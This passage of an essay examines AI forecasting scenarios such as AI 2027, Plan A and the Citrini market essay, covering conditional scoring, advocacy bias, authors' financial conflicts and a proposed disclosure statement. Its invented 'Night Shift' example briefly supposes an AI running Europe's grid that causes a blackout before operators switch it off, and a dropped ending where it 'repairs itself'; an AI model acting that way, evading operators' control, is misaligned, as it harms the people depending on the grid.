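The critic who called the story overwhelmingly pro-American thinks many readers have taken it as a warning about competition with China. As evidence, the critic cites a podcast interview with JD Vance, the American vice-president, who said he had read the scenario. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

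Another commenter found the same answer encouraging. The US government had wanted to beat China in new technologies for a decade before *AI 2027* came out, so when Vice President Vance didn't dismiss a pause, it may have been because he understood the danger of losing control. Nobody knows what Vance would have said if he hadn't read the scenario, and one interview doesn't show which message most officials took from the scenario.

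Authors can't prevent these effects, but they can still score a warning that people heeded if they make the forecast conditional. The team worried about spies could give a 60 per cent chance of theft if companies keep their present security, and 15 per cent if at least three of the five largest meet a named standard by the end of 2027. If they meet it, only the 15 per cent forecast is scored. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. If no theft follows, the team scores 0.15², or about 0.02. An unconditional forecast of 60 per cent would have scored 0.6², or 0.36, even though companies had acted on the warning.

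The team can also publish an overall figure that allows for its own influence. If it thinks that the companies have a 20 per cent chance of meeting the standard, including any effect of the warning, the overall chance of theft is:

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 60% = 51%

The condition has to be precise, or any forecaster who turns out to be wrong can claim that people heeded the warning. Even then, nobody can test the 60 per cent figure once the companies meet the standard, and an advocate would want to exaggerate that figure. A team that makes many conditional forecasts is more likely to have some of its frightening ones tested.

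The difference between 60 and 15 per cent also does not necessarily measure the standard's effect. Companies that adopt it voluntarily may be more careful in other ways, so they might have lost fewer models even without it. A team that recommends a law should therefore estimate what would happen if the government imposed the standard on companies that would otherwise ignore it.

### The case for letting advocates forecast

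Few people who don't care about the result of a forecast would do the work of making one, even if leaving it to them might seem safer. The *Plan A* team spent a year on its question, and people seldom do that for a question that doesn't matter to them.

Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) points out that a science agency has reasons to describe the projects it has funded too favorably, while an outside forecaster can be more candid and usually has a public record of past scores. It also concludes that even the top forecasters are only slightly more accurate than experts, and that officials often need an explanation more than a percentage. Advocates who have spent years on a subject can often provide that explanation.

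Advocates who publish their forecasts also attract people who want to prove them wrong. Critics found serious errors in the *AI 2027* timelines model within months because the team had released the code. The Social Security actuaries kept much of their data and method private and went more than 70 years without a full outside check. Committing to a forecast publicly can also make forecasters stubborn, as it apparently did with the actuaries. It therefore helps most when outsiders can examine how the forecast was made and the forecasters expect to change their minds in public.

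Authors forbidden to state their policy views would still hold them. The transit forecasts were useful to politicians because they looked like neutral analysis. A reader who knows that an author wants a slowdown can at least examine more closely the inputs that favour one. Combining exploration and advocacy is therefore probably worth the risk, provided that readers can find the forecast, check it and score it without accepting the policy.

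### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is for authors to write down their estimates before they discuss policy, not merely before they start drafting. They can change the estimates later, but should give a reason each time and keep the old versions.

Kashin and colleagues similarly suggest that experts who supply inputs should not see how their answers would affect the forecast until they have given them. At the Social Security Administration, people choosing assumptions about death rates could see how each choice would affect the pension funds. A scenario team can avoid this by asking a chip specialist how fast production will grow, without mentioning that a high answer would bring superintelligence forward from 2031 to 2029.

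Larger organisations can have different people write the forecast and the recommendation. AI Futures Project separates the documents without separating the teams. Full separation has a drawback, because people working on a policy often discover something the forecast left out, as the group did with verification technology. The policy team should be free to point out such gaps, as long as the forecasters decide what to change and record who asked.

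Reviewers are most useful when they would prefer a different answer from the forecasters. A team that supports a slowdown could ask an opponent of one to name the five inputs they find least credible, then publish the list with its replies. Requiring replies is essential. Social Security's outside experts repeatedly recommended changes to how the actuaries forecast lifespans, and the actuaries often kept their assumptions without answering the experts' arguments.

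Flyvbjerg and Bester propose correcting each new forecast by the average error in similar past forecasts. Britain and Denmark require this method for public investments. If past rail projects cost 40 per cent more than planned, the planner adds 40 per cent to the next estimate. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that adding the same percentage to every project makes budgets more realistic but doesn't change which projects look best. AI forecasters have very few past scenarios to learn from, and if they use only the famous ones, their correction will reflect whatever made those scenarios famous.

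Flyvbjerg and Bester also want forecasters to face consequences for bad forecasts. They cite litigation over Sydney's Lane Cove tunnel, which went bankrupt after it drew less than half the predicted traffic. Punishing scenario writers would mostly encourage vagueness, since nobody can prove that "AI may cause serious disruption" was wrong. Publishing a record of forecasters' scores is a milder penalty that also rewards those who are accurate.

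Those scores will mean little unless the team sets the rules before the results come in, as the disputes over grading *AI 2027* showed. The team can also break its errors down by assumption, as Warshawsky says most other pension plans regularly do to learn whether interest rates or something else caused a shortfall. It would then notice if its largest errors kept turning up in the assumptions that helped its case.

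The change in American transit funding suggests another safeguard, which is to make the argument depend less on the forecast. Suppose a security law would cost $1 billion and would halve the chance of a theft that does $100 billion of damage. The law is worth its cost if the chance of the theft without it is above 2 per cent. An author who states this threshold can recommend the law whether the true figure is 5 per cent or 50, and so has much less to gain by distorting the estimate.

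## Declaring money, affiliations and policy preferences

Both policy preferences and financial interests can bias a scenario. Some authors profit if readers sell a share or renew a grant, and readers can allow for this only if they know about it. Many readers of the Citrini scenario in February 2026 didn't know about the financial interests behind it.

### The Citrini essay

"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" is set on 30 June 2028. American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 share index is 38 per cent below its peak of October 2026. The crisis in the story happens because AI works extremely well. Companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and other companies protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more jobs. Software companies then default on their loans. By the end, the $13 trillion mortgage market is in doubt, because well-paid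 people borrowed assuming they would keep their salaries.

The story names more than a dozen real companies. ServiceNow charges its customers for each user, so it loses revenue when they lay off staff. DoorDash loses its customers' loyalty once AI agents compare every delivery app for them. The agents also avoid card fees by paying in digital currency, which hurts Mastercard and American Express. Citrini also printed invented headlines credited to real news organisations, including one in which ServiceNow's shares fall 18 per cent.

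In the preface, the authors call all this "a scenario, not a prediction". At the end they add that they are certain some of it won't happen, but that investors still have time to check which of their holdings depend on assumptions that won't last the decade. Most investors who read that would wonder what to sell.

### The next trading day

Citrini published the essay on Sunday 22 February. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent and the Dow Jones index 1.7 per cent, according to Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*. Companies named in the essay fell much further. Quartz reported that DoorDash and the software company Monday.com each lost about 7 per cent, and quoted a former Morgan Stanley analyst who said "every stock that got mentioned got mauled". Fahrutdinov, in *“Alchemist” who earned 200%*, reports that shares in software developers fell by more than 4 per cent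 and that bank shares had their worst day since April 2025.

President Trump had also said on Saturday that he would raise a new worldwide tariff from 10 to 15 per cent. Anthropic had a new tool that finds security flaws in code, and shares in the security company CrowdStrike fell 9.8 per cent. Choe, reporting for the Associated Press, attributed the day's losses to the tariffs, the tool and a general fear of AI competition, and didn't mention Citrini. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first AI selloff "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

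The essay does seem partly responsible for the falls, since a general tariff can't easily explain why DoorDash fell seven times as far as the index. But investors had already been selling shares in companies that AI was likely to hurt, so some of the companies the essay named might have fallen anyway. A fair test would compare them with similar companies that it left out.

### Who stood to gain

Alap Shah, who supplied the idea for the essay, is the founder and chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management. Hidden Forces' *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming* describes Lotus as a long-short fund, meaning that it buys some shares and shorts others, typically by borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If a share fell 7 per cent in a day, a fund that was short $10 million of it would make about $700,000.

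Shah has said his firm held short positions. The essay's acknowledgements list him as a co-author, name his firm and recommend the rest of his series, but don't mention any positions.

This doesn't show that Shah wanted to push prices down. An investor who expects AI to hurt software companies may well both bet against them and write about it, and the bet is some evidence of sincerity. But anyone deciding on Monday morning whether to sell needed to know that one of the authors might profit if they did. Some professional short sellers disclose their positions. When Hindenburg Research accused the Adani Group of fraud in January 2023, it stated in the report that it had taken a short position in the group, so readers could allow for that when they checked the evidence.

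James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, told Bloomberg that the reaction surprised him and that he wouldn't have made the essay free if he had expected it to move shares. According to Fahrutdinov, Citrini had no short positions in ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, and its model portfolio included Nvidia and Alphabet and wasn't built for a financial crisis. That is a decent answer for Citrini, but it covers only three companies and doesn't cover Lotus.

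A research firm can also profit from a scenario without betting on it. Citrini sells subscriptions, and the essay ends with a sign-up button. Within six weeks, Citrini had also published a note on companies that serve or police AI agents, some of which it thought investors had wrongly sold off along with the rest of the software industry. This is normal for a firm that sells investment ideas, but it means that a firm with no short positions can still have a financial interest in its scenario.

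In the essay's story, Washington considers a tax on AI computing to help pay displaced workers, and a public share in the returns from AI. The narrator credits the administration for considering such proposals but complains that politicians are too slow. The preface also links to two companion pieces by Shah, and the third part of his series proposes an "American Prosperity Compact" for managing job losses. Shah called for an AI tax two days after publication, but he probably had the idea before the market reacted. The preface could have stated his policy preferences in one sentence.

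The essay's critics also had interests. Fortune (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, which makes its money trading shares, published a rebuttal based on current economic data. It's hard to guess which conclusion would have suited the firm, but readers could check its data either way.

### A forecast with a fund attached

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and expected huge spending on chips and electricity along the way. He openly stated his policy preferences, which included much tighter security at AI companies and an American lead over China.

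Aschenbrenner was open about his financial interest from the start. The website that carried the essays disclosed that he had recently founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, and named its main backers. Someone who came across the argument in a summary or a podcast clip could easily have missed this.

The fund was named after the essay and bet on its thesis. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) describes a $24 billion fund that invested in companies supplying AI with memory chips and data centres, and shorted software companies such as Adobe.

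In July 2026 both bets went wrong. Four of the fund's largest holdings from the spring each fell by more than 35 per cent in the month, while the software shares rose. Borrowing made the losses worse. If an investor with $100 borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares, a 35 per cent fall leaves $130, of which $100 is owed to the lender. The investor has lost 70 per cent, and the lender may demand more cash at once (a margin call). The fund's banks made margin calls, and the fund sold much of its portfolio to the hedge fund Citadel. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* that by early August the fund had made a new bet of $400 million.

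Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund lost 65 per cent over the whole quarter but was up 88.5 per cent for the year to September. These figures imply that $100 invested in January had grown to about $539 by the end of June (188.5 ÷ 0.35). Someone who saw those gains and invested $100 at the end of June had $35 left three months later.

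The losses don't refute the essay. A correct forecast of heavy spending on chips earns nothing if investors already expect that spending, because share prices already reflect it. A fund can also be right about 2027 but run out of cash in July 2026. For the same reasons, the earlier gains don't show that the essay's claims about superintelligence are true.

An investment can be evidence that an author is sincere and also give them a motive to persuade. Much depends on whether the author profits when the forecast comes true or when people believe it. An author who opens a short position before publication and closes it the next day profits if the story scares readers into selling, even if nothing in it ever happens. An author with a stake they can't sell for ten years profits mainly if AI really does become valuable. Aschenbrenner's fund held shares it could sell on any day, but also a private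 stake in Anthropic before that company went public in November 2026. Readers of his next essay would want to know that he has told investors both that he remains very positive about Anthropic at its offering price and that the fund might shift away from it.

### Interests that aren't investments

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that describes its income as donations and grants, so it doesn't profit directly when a share price moves. *AI 2027* includes short author biographies, which disclose that Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and that Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI regulation. The scenario does not mention that Jonas Vollmer, the project's chief operating officer, helped to manage an AI venture fund and foundation, but the project's staff page did in 2025.

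Readers can't always tell which way an affiliation might bias an author. A former employee may know a company well, dislike it, and own part of it. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back former employees' equity. His refusal is strong evidence that he wasn't speaking out of financial interest. If he still has the equity, he is arguing against that interest when he asks governments to slow the industry down, and disclosing that he owns it would help his case.

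Grants create a subtler pressure. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophes has more reason to renew a team's grant if the team's work makes catastrophes look worth preventing, even if the foundation never tells the team what to write. In its grant application, the Centre for Future Generations promised to build urgency, which a scenario about a dull future wouldn't do. The British Government Office for Science doesn't depend on foundations, but it serves ministers who want AI to make the economy grow.

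Disclosing a funder late can badly damage confidence in a result, even if nobody shows that the money affected the work. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. It did not reveal that OpenAI had paid for the work until December, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems, which made outsiders doubt the score. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding sooner, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder.

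### Should experts keep their preferences out?

Policy preferences are harder to deal with than financial interests, because an author can sell shares but can't stop having preferences. Conservation scientists have argued about this for decades.

Robert Lackey, a fisheries scientist who worked for many years at the US Environmental Protection Agency, criticizes what he calls "normative science" in *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy* (2007). He means information that rests on an assumed and usually unstated policy preference. (This has little to do with the normative scenarios in the typology of Börjeson and colleagues.) A biologist who writes that a dam has "degraded" a river has already decided that the undammed river was better, but a farmer who irrigates from the reservoir may think the dam improved it. Lackey wants the biologist to report how many fish and how much water there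 are, and to leave "better" and "worse" to the public and its officials. He fears that people will stop trusting science if scientists keep slipping their preferences into it.

Michael Nelson, an environmental philosopher, and John Vucetich, an ecologist, took the other side in *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists* (2009). They examined the usual arguments for and against advocacy and found many of them weak. They argued that scientists are citizens first and scientists second, and that advocacy is nearly unavoidable. They concluded that scientists should advocate as well as they can, in a justified and transparent way. Justifying a position requires defending its ethical premises as well as its facts, because fish counts alone cannot establish that people ought to remove a dam.

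Both sides object to hidden advocacy. They disagree about whether an expert can avoid advocacy altogether, and about whether open advocacy would do harm.

Lackey's rule works well for single sentences in a scenario. A writer can replace "America falls behind" with "the leading Chinese model comes out two months earlier" and lose only the implied preference. The rule doesn't help much with the choice of story, because there is no neutral way to decide whether to write about job losses, a stolen model or a cure for cancer. The British government's scenarios follow something close to Lackey's rule and still lean slightly towards intervention. For scenarios as a whole, Nelson and Vucetich seem to be right, but an author who agrees with them can still apply Lackey's rule to every forecast in the story.

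### Is it enough to declare one's values?

Some philosophers of science doubt that a declaration solves the problem. The difficulty goes back to Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. That decision depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is safe than that a belt buckle is sound.

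Suppose the evidence suggests a 5 to 20 per cent chance that AI will help amateurs make a dangerous virus by 2029. The evidence doesn't settle which figure to use, so an author who mostly fears missing a disaster builds the story around 20 per cent, while one who mostly fears needless regulation chooses 5 per cent.

Heather Douglas, in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), accepts that values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but not that they can replace evidence. By her standard, the first author may choose 20 per cent as a cautious planning figure but may not raise it to 30 to win support for a regulation. Daniel McKaughan and Kevin Elliott have argued that scientists should be open about such choices so that readers can "backtrack", or see where values came in and work out what they would conclude with different ones.

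Backtracking is difficult in practice. If the author discloses only that "we favour caution", a reader who doesn't favour caution can't get from 20 back to 5. Andrew Schroeder has similarly objected that a reader who learns that a scientist has different values may be left with a result they can't use. He would prefer scientists working for the public to use values that the public has endorsed democratically. That might suit a government office, but it's less clear why a private group should write scenarios from values it doesn't share. The public also hasn't voted on how much risk from AI is acceptable.

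Stephen John raised a different worry in 2018. Many people believe that good science contains no value judgements, so they may trust a good forecast less than they should if they learn how it was made.

These objections count against relying on a declaration alone, but saying nothing would leave readers with the same result and even less idea of how to adjust it. In the virus example, the author can print the whole range, say which end the story uses and explain why, so that readers don't have to reconstruct any of this themselves.

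### What happens when advisers disclose

Experiments give another reason for caution about disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a value to each guesser. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some guessers about this incentive.

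| What advisers were paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

The advice was $4 higher when the conflict was disclosed. The guessers discounted it by about $6 instead of $3, but this didn't make up for the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and that they may also feel freer to exaggerate once they have given fair warning.

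Disclosure may also pressure people to follow the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser admitted a conflict of interest, but became more likely to follow the recommendation because refusing would have seemed like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Readers of a scenario rarely meet its writers, so this problem probably matters less to them than to a patient facing a surgeon. But scenario writers are just as tempted to exaggerate as advisers are.

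Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and people got better advice. A fund manager who has to print "my fund is short these six companies" above an essay may decide to close the positions first, or to leave the companies out. A disclosure rule can therefore help even if no one reads the disclosure.

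Readers who do look at disclosures may adjust in the wrong way, or not at all. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded its trial, even when the trial was rigorous. In a later experiment at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) disclosed authors' conflicts of interest to some peer reviewers but not others. The disclosures made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings.

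Disclosures are more useful for deciding which claims to check than for adjusting a forecast, because a reader can't calculate the size of the adjustment from a statement like "we received a grant." If an author has shorted software stocks, for example, a reader can start by checking the claims about software.

### Does advocacy cost experts their credibility?

Lackey's fear about trust can be partly tested. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by an invented climate scientist. The posts ranged from a plain scientific finding to calls for particular policies. Calling for action on climate change in general, or for limits on emissions from coal plants, didn't hurt the scientist's credibility. Only a call to build more nuclear power stations damaged it. The study tested one post by a stranger, so it can't show how years of campaigning would affect trust,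 but it is evidence against the idea that any advocacy destroys it.

Taking a side in party politics seems riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Floyd Zhang (2023) later told a random half of about 4,000 Americans about it. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and became less interested in its articles on Covid-19. Biden supporters hardly changed their view of the journal.

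Elliott and colleagues (2017) came closest to testing a disclosure of values. They had people read about a scientist studying BPA, a chemical in some plastics. In some versions, the scientist acknowledged personal values. Doing so seemed to make the scientist somewhat less credible, but the effect depended on whether the reader shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against them.

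An author who declares a preference may therefore be at a disadvantage to a rival who hides one, unless somebody discovers it. Authors who want a slowdown can expect to lose some readers who don't, particularly if AI policy becomes a partisan issue. They can win some back by publishing results that weaken their case, as the AI Futures Project did when it moved its forecasts later.

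## Writing and checking a disclosure statement

Authors who declare their preferences would be at less of a disadvantage against rivals who hide them if everyone had to answer the same questions. No government or professional body seems to require this for AI scenarios. But intelligence analysts, climate scientists and stock analysts all work under written rules, and a scenario writer can borrow enough from those rules for a short disclosure statement. The nine items proposed here are voluntary and come largely from those rules.

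A voluntary standard can still have an effect. In *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, Ascher suggests that if a protocol for reporting uncertainty became accepted as best practice, forecasters who ignored it would risk their reputations. But the standard has to require the right information. Ascher cites a 2003 survey of the manuals that traffic engineers use to calculate how many cars a road can carry. None had a procedure for handling uncertainty, so an engineer could follow the manual exactly and still report a single average figure.

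### Rules from other fields

American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose present form dates from 2015. They must explain how uncertain their main judgements are, using terms with fixed probability ranges, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 per cent. They must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They may not shape an assessment to support a policy.

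Most of this suits a best-guess scenario, but a recommendation scenario would break the last rule from the start. The likelihood terms also don't go below 1 per cent, and a story with many steps can easily be less likely than that.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It may work out what a goal would require, but it leaves the choice of goal to governments. In 2018 it reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030. A scenario writer can use the same conditional form: "If governments want five years between AI that automates research and superintelligence, they will have to limit training runs by 2029."

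The IPCC could stay neutral about 1.5°C partly because governments had already adopted it as an aim in the Paris Agreement. Governments have no such target for AI, so a writer who makes a scenario conditional on meeting a target has chosen that target and should say so. Writers who borrow the IPCC's vocabulary should also disclose that, because the IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 per cent.

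Stock analysts have the strictest rules on disclosing financial conflicts of interest. In the United States, Regulation AC, adopted in 2003, requires analysts at brokerage firms to certify that a report reflects their own views and to disclose whether any of their pay depends on those views. Rule 2241 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, requires them to disclose any financial interest in a company they cover, including a short position. The report's front page must include either the disclosure or a reference to where it appears.

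These rules probably wouldn't have covered the Citrini essay. They apply to brokerage firms, not independent newsletters, and Rule 2241 exempts general commentary on economic, political or market conditions. European rules cover more publishers. They impose a general duty to disclose conflicts and require professional recommenders to declare any net position above 0.5 per cent of a company's shares. For a company worth $50 billion, that threshold is $250 million, so on its own it would miss a short position large enough to make an author rich. Securities rules also provide little guidance on disclosing research grants or an author's favourite policy.

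Guidance for government foresight is mostly about method. The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit*, for instance, explains how to run workshops and build scenarios. The nearest thing to a disclosure rule is a list of seven principles in *AI Scenarios 2030*. Among other things, the scenarios should be independent of policy, balanced, and "stretching", meaning they push officials to question their assumptions. The last two can conflict, because a set chosen to unsettle officials won't be a balanced sample of what could happen. A disclosure statement should therefore identify the scenarios chosen for that reason. The principles also help little with a best-guess story, because they rule out predictions.

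### Nine things to declare

The statement starts with the scenario's purpose, because readers need to know it to criticise the scenario fairly. All four main cases include a disclaimer near the front that the text is not a recommendation, not a prediction, or not a statement of policy. A disclaimer leaves several possibilities open, so authors should also name the kind of scenario they have written and mark any parts that are of a different kind. *Plan A* does this well by separating its recommendation from its predictions.

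The statement should next give the likelihoods of the outcome, the storyline and each branch. Authors who would rather not give any should say so and explain why, as the Government Office for Science does. CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", only hints at a likelihood. Its preface expresses the hope that readers will be better prepared for "potential left tail risks". Investors use that phrase for unlikely bad outcomes, but they would act very differently on a 1 per cent risk than on a 15 per cent one.

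Authors should then give the order in which they wrote the story and list the endings they discarded, so that readers can tell which parts followed from earlier events and which were written to reach a chosen result. The introduction to *AI 2027* explains the order well but omits a failed attempt at a good ending in which alignment takes longer. Lifland described that attempt in an interview. Exploratory sets need this disclosure too. For example, a line on each of the eight combinations that experts did not choose for the first British set would show readers whether any were calm.

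The fourth item is the assumptions on which the conclusion depends. Authors can find them by changing one assumption at a time and checking whether the ending changes. A likely example is the Citrini essay's assumption that when 2 per cent of white-collar workers lose their jobs, discretionary (non-essential) spending falls by 3 to 4 per cent. In the essay, white-collar workers account for roughly 75 per cent of this spending, so if those who lost their jobs stopped it altogether, the total would fall by 1.5 per cent (0.02 × 0.75). CitriniResearch offers reasons for a larger fall, such as job losses among the highest earners and extra saving by colleagues who fear they will be next, but no calculation. A reader who thinks 1.5 per cent is closer to the truth should expect a much milder crisis.

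The list should include important omissions. Ascher notes that critics attacked the Club of Rome's models for omitting technological progress, and that the early versions also left out government responses to pollution. The reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post who doubted the politics of *Plan A* would have accepted a list of the assumptions behind it. *Plan A* does have a supplement on its assumptions, but *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Brussels set, puts an assumptions section in each scenario, where readers are more likely to see it.

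Authors also need to explain what their models contributed. For each important date or number, they can state whether a model produced it, whether they adjusted the model's output, or whether they chose it first and used the model as a check. One sentence of this kind in *AI 2027* would have spared its readers much confusion. Citrini's preface describes the essay as "modeling a scenario". A reader might take this to mean that the 10.2 per cent unemployment rate was calculated, but the essay doesn't describe a calculation.

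The sixth item is the policy the authors prefer, including any preference between the options at a branch point. They should also say whether they would still want that policy if the forecast turned out wrong.

The seventh item is the authors' interests. Authors who have none should write "none", because otherwise readers can't tell whether there were no interests or nobody asked. Regulation AC similarly requires analysts to certify that their pay doesn't depend on their views or disclose that it does. The Citrini scenario had a good example in Hunterbrook, whose Sam Koppelman it thanks for proofreading. Hunterbrook is a newsroom with an affiliated hedge fund, and it tells readers at the top of an article when the fund has bet on the story.

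A disclosure statement should name the funders. One version of the AI Futures Project's website mentions only donations and grants, while another names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "a major individual donor" as the main sources. The second version is much more useful because a reader can look up the fund and learn that Jaan Tallinn, who has supplied much of its money, also led an early investment round in Anthropic. If he has kept his shares, he probably has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown. Readers can't check the unnamed donor's interests in the same way.

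The eighth item is who disagreed. A long list of reviewers makes a scenario look widely accepted, even if half of them thought it was wrong. The front page of *AI 2027* mentions feedback from over 100 people and quotes praise from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but no criticism. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments together with the authors' replies. A small team could publish the two or three most serious objections, naming the reviewers if they consent. Ascher describes projects that go further by showing several experts' forecasts side by side without forcing a consensus. He also warns that forecasters may agree only because they share the same outlook, methods and data.

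The last two items are a date for scoring the forecasts and a log of revisions. The log should give the date of each change, the reason for it and a link to the old version. ICD 203 similarly requires analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from their earlier ones. A scoring date commits the authors to look back even if the results are embarrassing. Some of Citrini's invented statistics were for dates up to the end of 2026, including a fall in American job openings below 5.5 million that October, but the essay gave no date for comparing them with the real figures.

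Exploratory scenario sets that contain forecasts also need a scoring date. For example, the Government Office for Science forecasts a highly concentrated market for the most advanced AI. Anyone can check that forecast in 2030, provided the Office first defines "highly concentrated".

### What belongs on the first screen

All nine items should appear in brief before the story starts, with explanations in notes. If space is short, the purpose, the likelihoods, the preferred policy and the interests should take priority, because they affect how a reader interprets the rest. The supporting calculations, full biographies, reviewers' comments and old versions can come later, as long as the first screen links to them.

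Few readers may open a footnote or a folded box, and some can't. The AI Futures Project offers *Plan A* as audio, and a listener hears a footnote only if the narrator reads it. The Citrini essay calls Alap Shah "our friend" in its preface but doesn't name his investment firm until the acknowledgements, several thousand words later, so someone who stopped halfway wouldn't have learned from it that he ran a fund.

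People also share a chart or a screenshot of the most frightening paragraph without the disclosure on the front page. Authors can't prevent this, but they can put a short note in the chart itself, such as "This is one of two endings, and we give it a 3% chance."

### Four scenarios against the list

The table shows where each item appears on the scenarios' own pages and linked sites. "Not prominent" means the item is missing from the obvious places, though a long supplement might still mention it.

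| Item | *AI 2027* | *Plan A* | *AI Scenarios 2030* | Citrini essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Up front | Up front | Up front | Up front |
| Likelihoods | Most likely year up front; none for the two endings | In a supplement | Explicitly left out | None, only "tail risks" |
| Order of writing and discarded endings | Order up front; discarded endings not prominent | An early version, in a separate blog post | Method chapter | Only who had the idea |
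| Key assumptions | Spread over boxes and supplements | In a supplement | No UK policy, up front; others in later chapters | Not listed |
| Role of models | Supplements, but their link to the dates is unclear | Supplements on takeoff, computing and the economy | Expert judgement, explained in the method chapter | Not explained |
| Preferred policy | In a box at the branch point | Up front | "Not a statement of policy", though one finding favours intervention | Not in the preface |
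| Interests | Biographies up front; funders on the group's website | Funders on the group's website | Government partners up front | Co-author's firm at the end; no positions |
| Reviewers who disagreed | Not prominent | Authors' differing estimates, in a supplement | Changes made after peer review, but not prominent dissent | None |
| Scoring date and revision log | Dated corrections; no scoring date | Not prominent | Changes since the earlier set; no scoring date | None |

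All four state their purpose at the front, which is the easiest item to include. They are weakest on dissent and scoring dates, probably because both invite criticism.

*Plan A* discloses the most, but readers have to search for much of it. Its front page links to 17 supplements. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, highlights two of the most important figures: the low odds *Plan A* gives of the plan happening, and its estimate of about a 48 per cent chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. Both would fit in one sentence of the introduction, next to the statement that the plan isn't a prediction.

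The Citrini essay does worst, and its gaps matter more than they would elsewhere because readers could trade on it the next morning. But it was a free post by a small firm that didn't expect such a large audience. *AI Scenarios 2030* has the fewest serious gaps for its purpose. Its least obvious interest is that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which helped to produce it, is also responsible for growing Britain's AI industry. The foreword names the department, but a foreign reader may not know about that responsibility.

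### A model statement

The statement below is for *Night Shift*, an invented scenario with two endings.

> *Night Shift* explores how an AI running Europe's power grid could fail. It is not our best guess of what will happen. We expect such an AI to cause a week-long blackout by the end of 2032 in 12 out of 100 futures. Events reach our branch point in 6 of the 100. Operators switch the AI off in time in 2 of those 6 and suffer the blackout in 3, and the remaining one ends some other way. We wrote the blackout ending first and dropped an ending where the AI repairs itself. Both remaining endings assume engineers can't check the AI's decisions. We used no model. We favour compulsory manual controls, and one of us advises a company that sells them. One reviewer would lower our blackout estimate from 12 to 4. We will score our forecasts in January 2033. Notes and revisions are on page 40.

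A reader can work out from these figures that nine of the 12 blackouts (12 − 3) happen in ways the story doesn't describe. The reader also knows to start by checking the claim that manual controls would help, because one author gains if people believe it.

In the notes, the authors should divide the three blackout futures into those where operators never tried to switch the AI off and those where they tried too late, so that readers can tell how much the decision matters. They should also describe the sixth future, in which the AI may have been working properly all along, and explain why they dropped the ending where it repairs itself. Readers would find it useful to know if the authors thought that ending implausible. If they dropped it because it was dull, they should tell readers that calmer futures exist.

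### Objections

The statement for *Night Shift* takes about half a minute to read, which is very little for a 90-page scenario, though some authors will still complain about the length. The greater danger is that disclosure statements will grow. Disclosures in stock research can run to several pages of small print because firms add a sentence whenever a lawyer identifies a new risk and rarely remove one. A limit of 150 words would force authors to include only the most important information.

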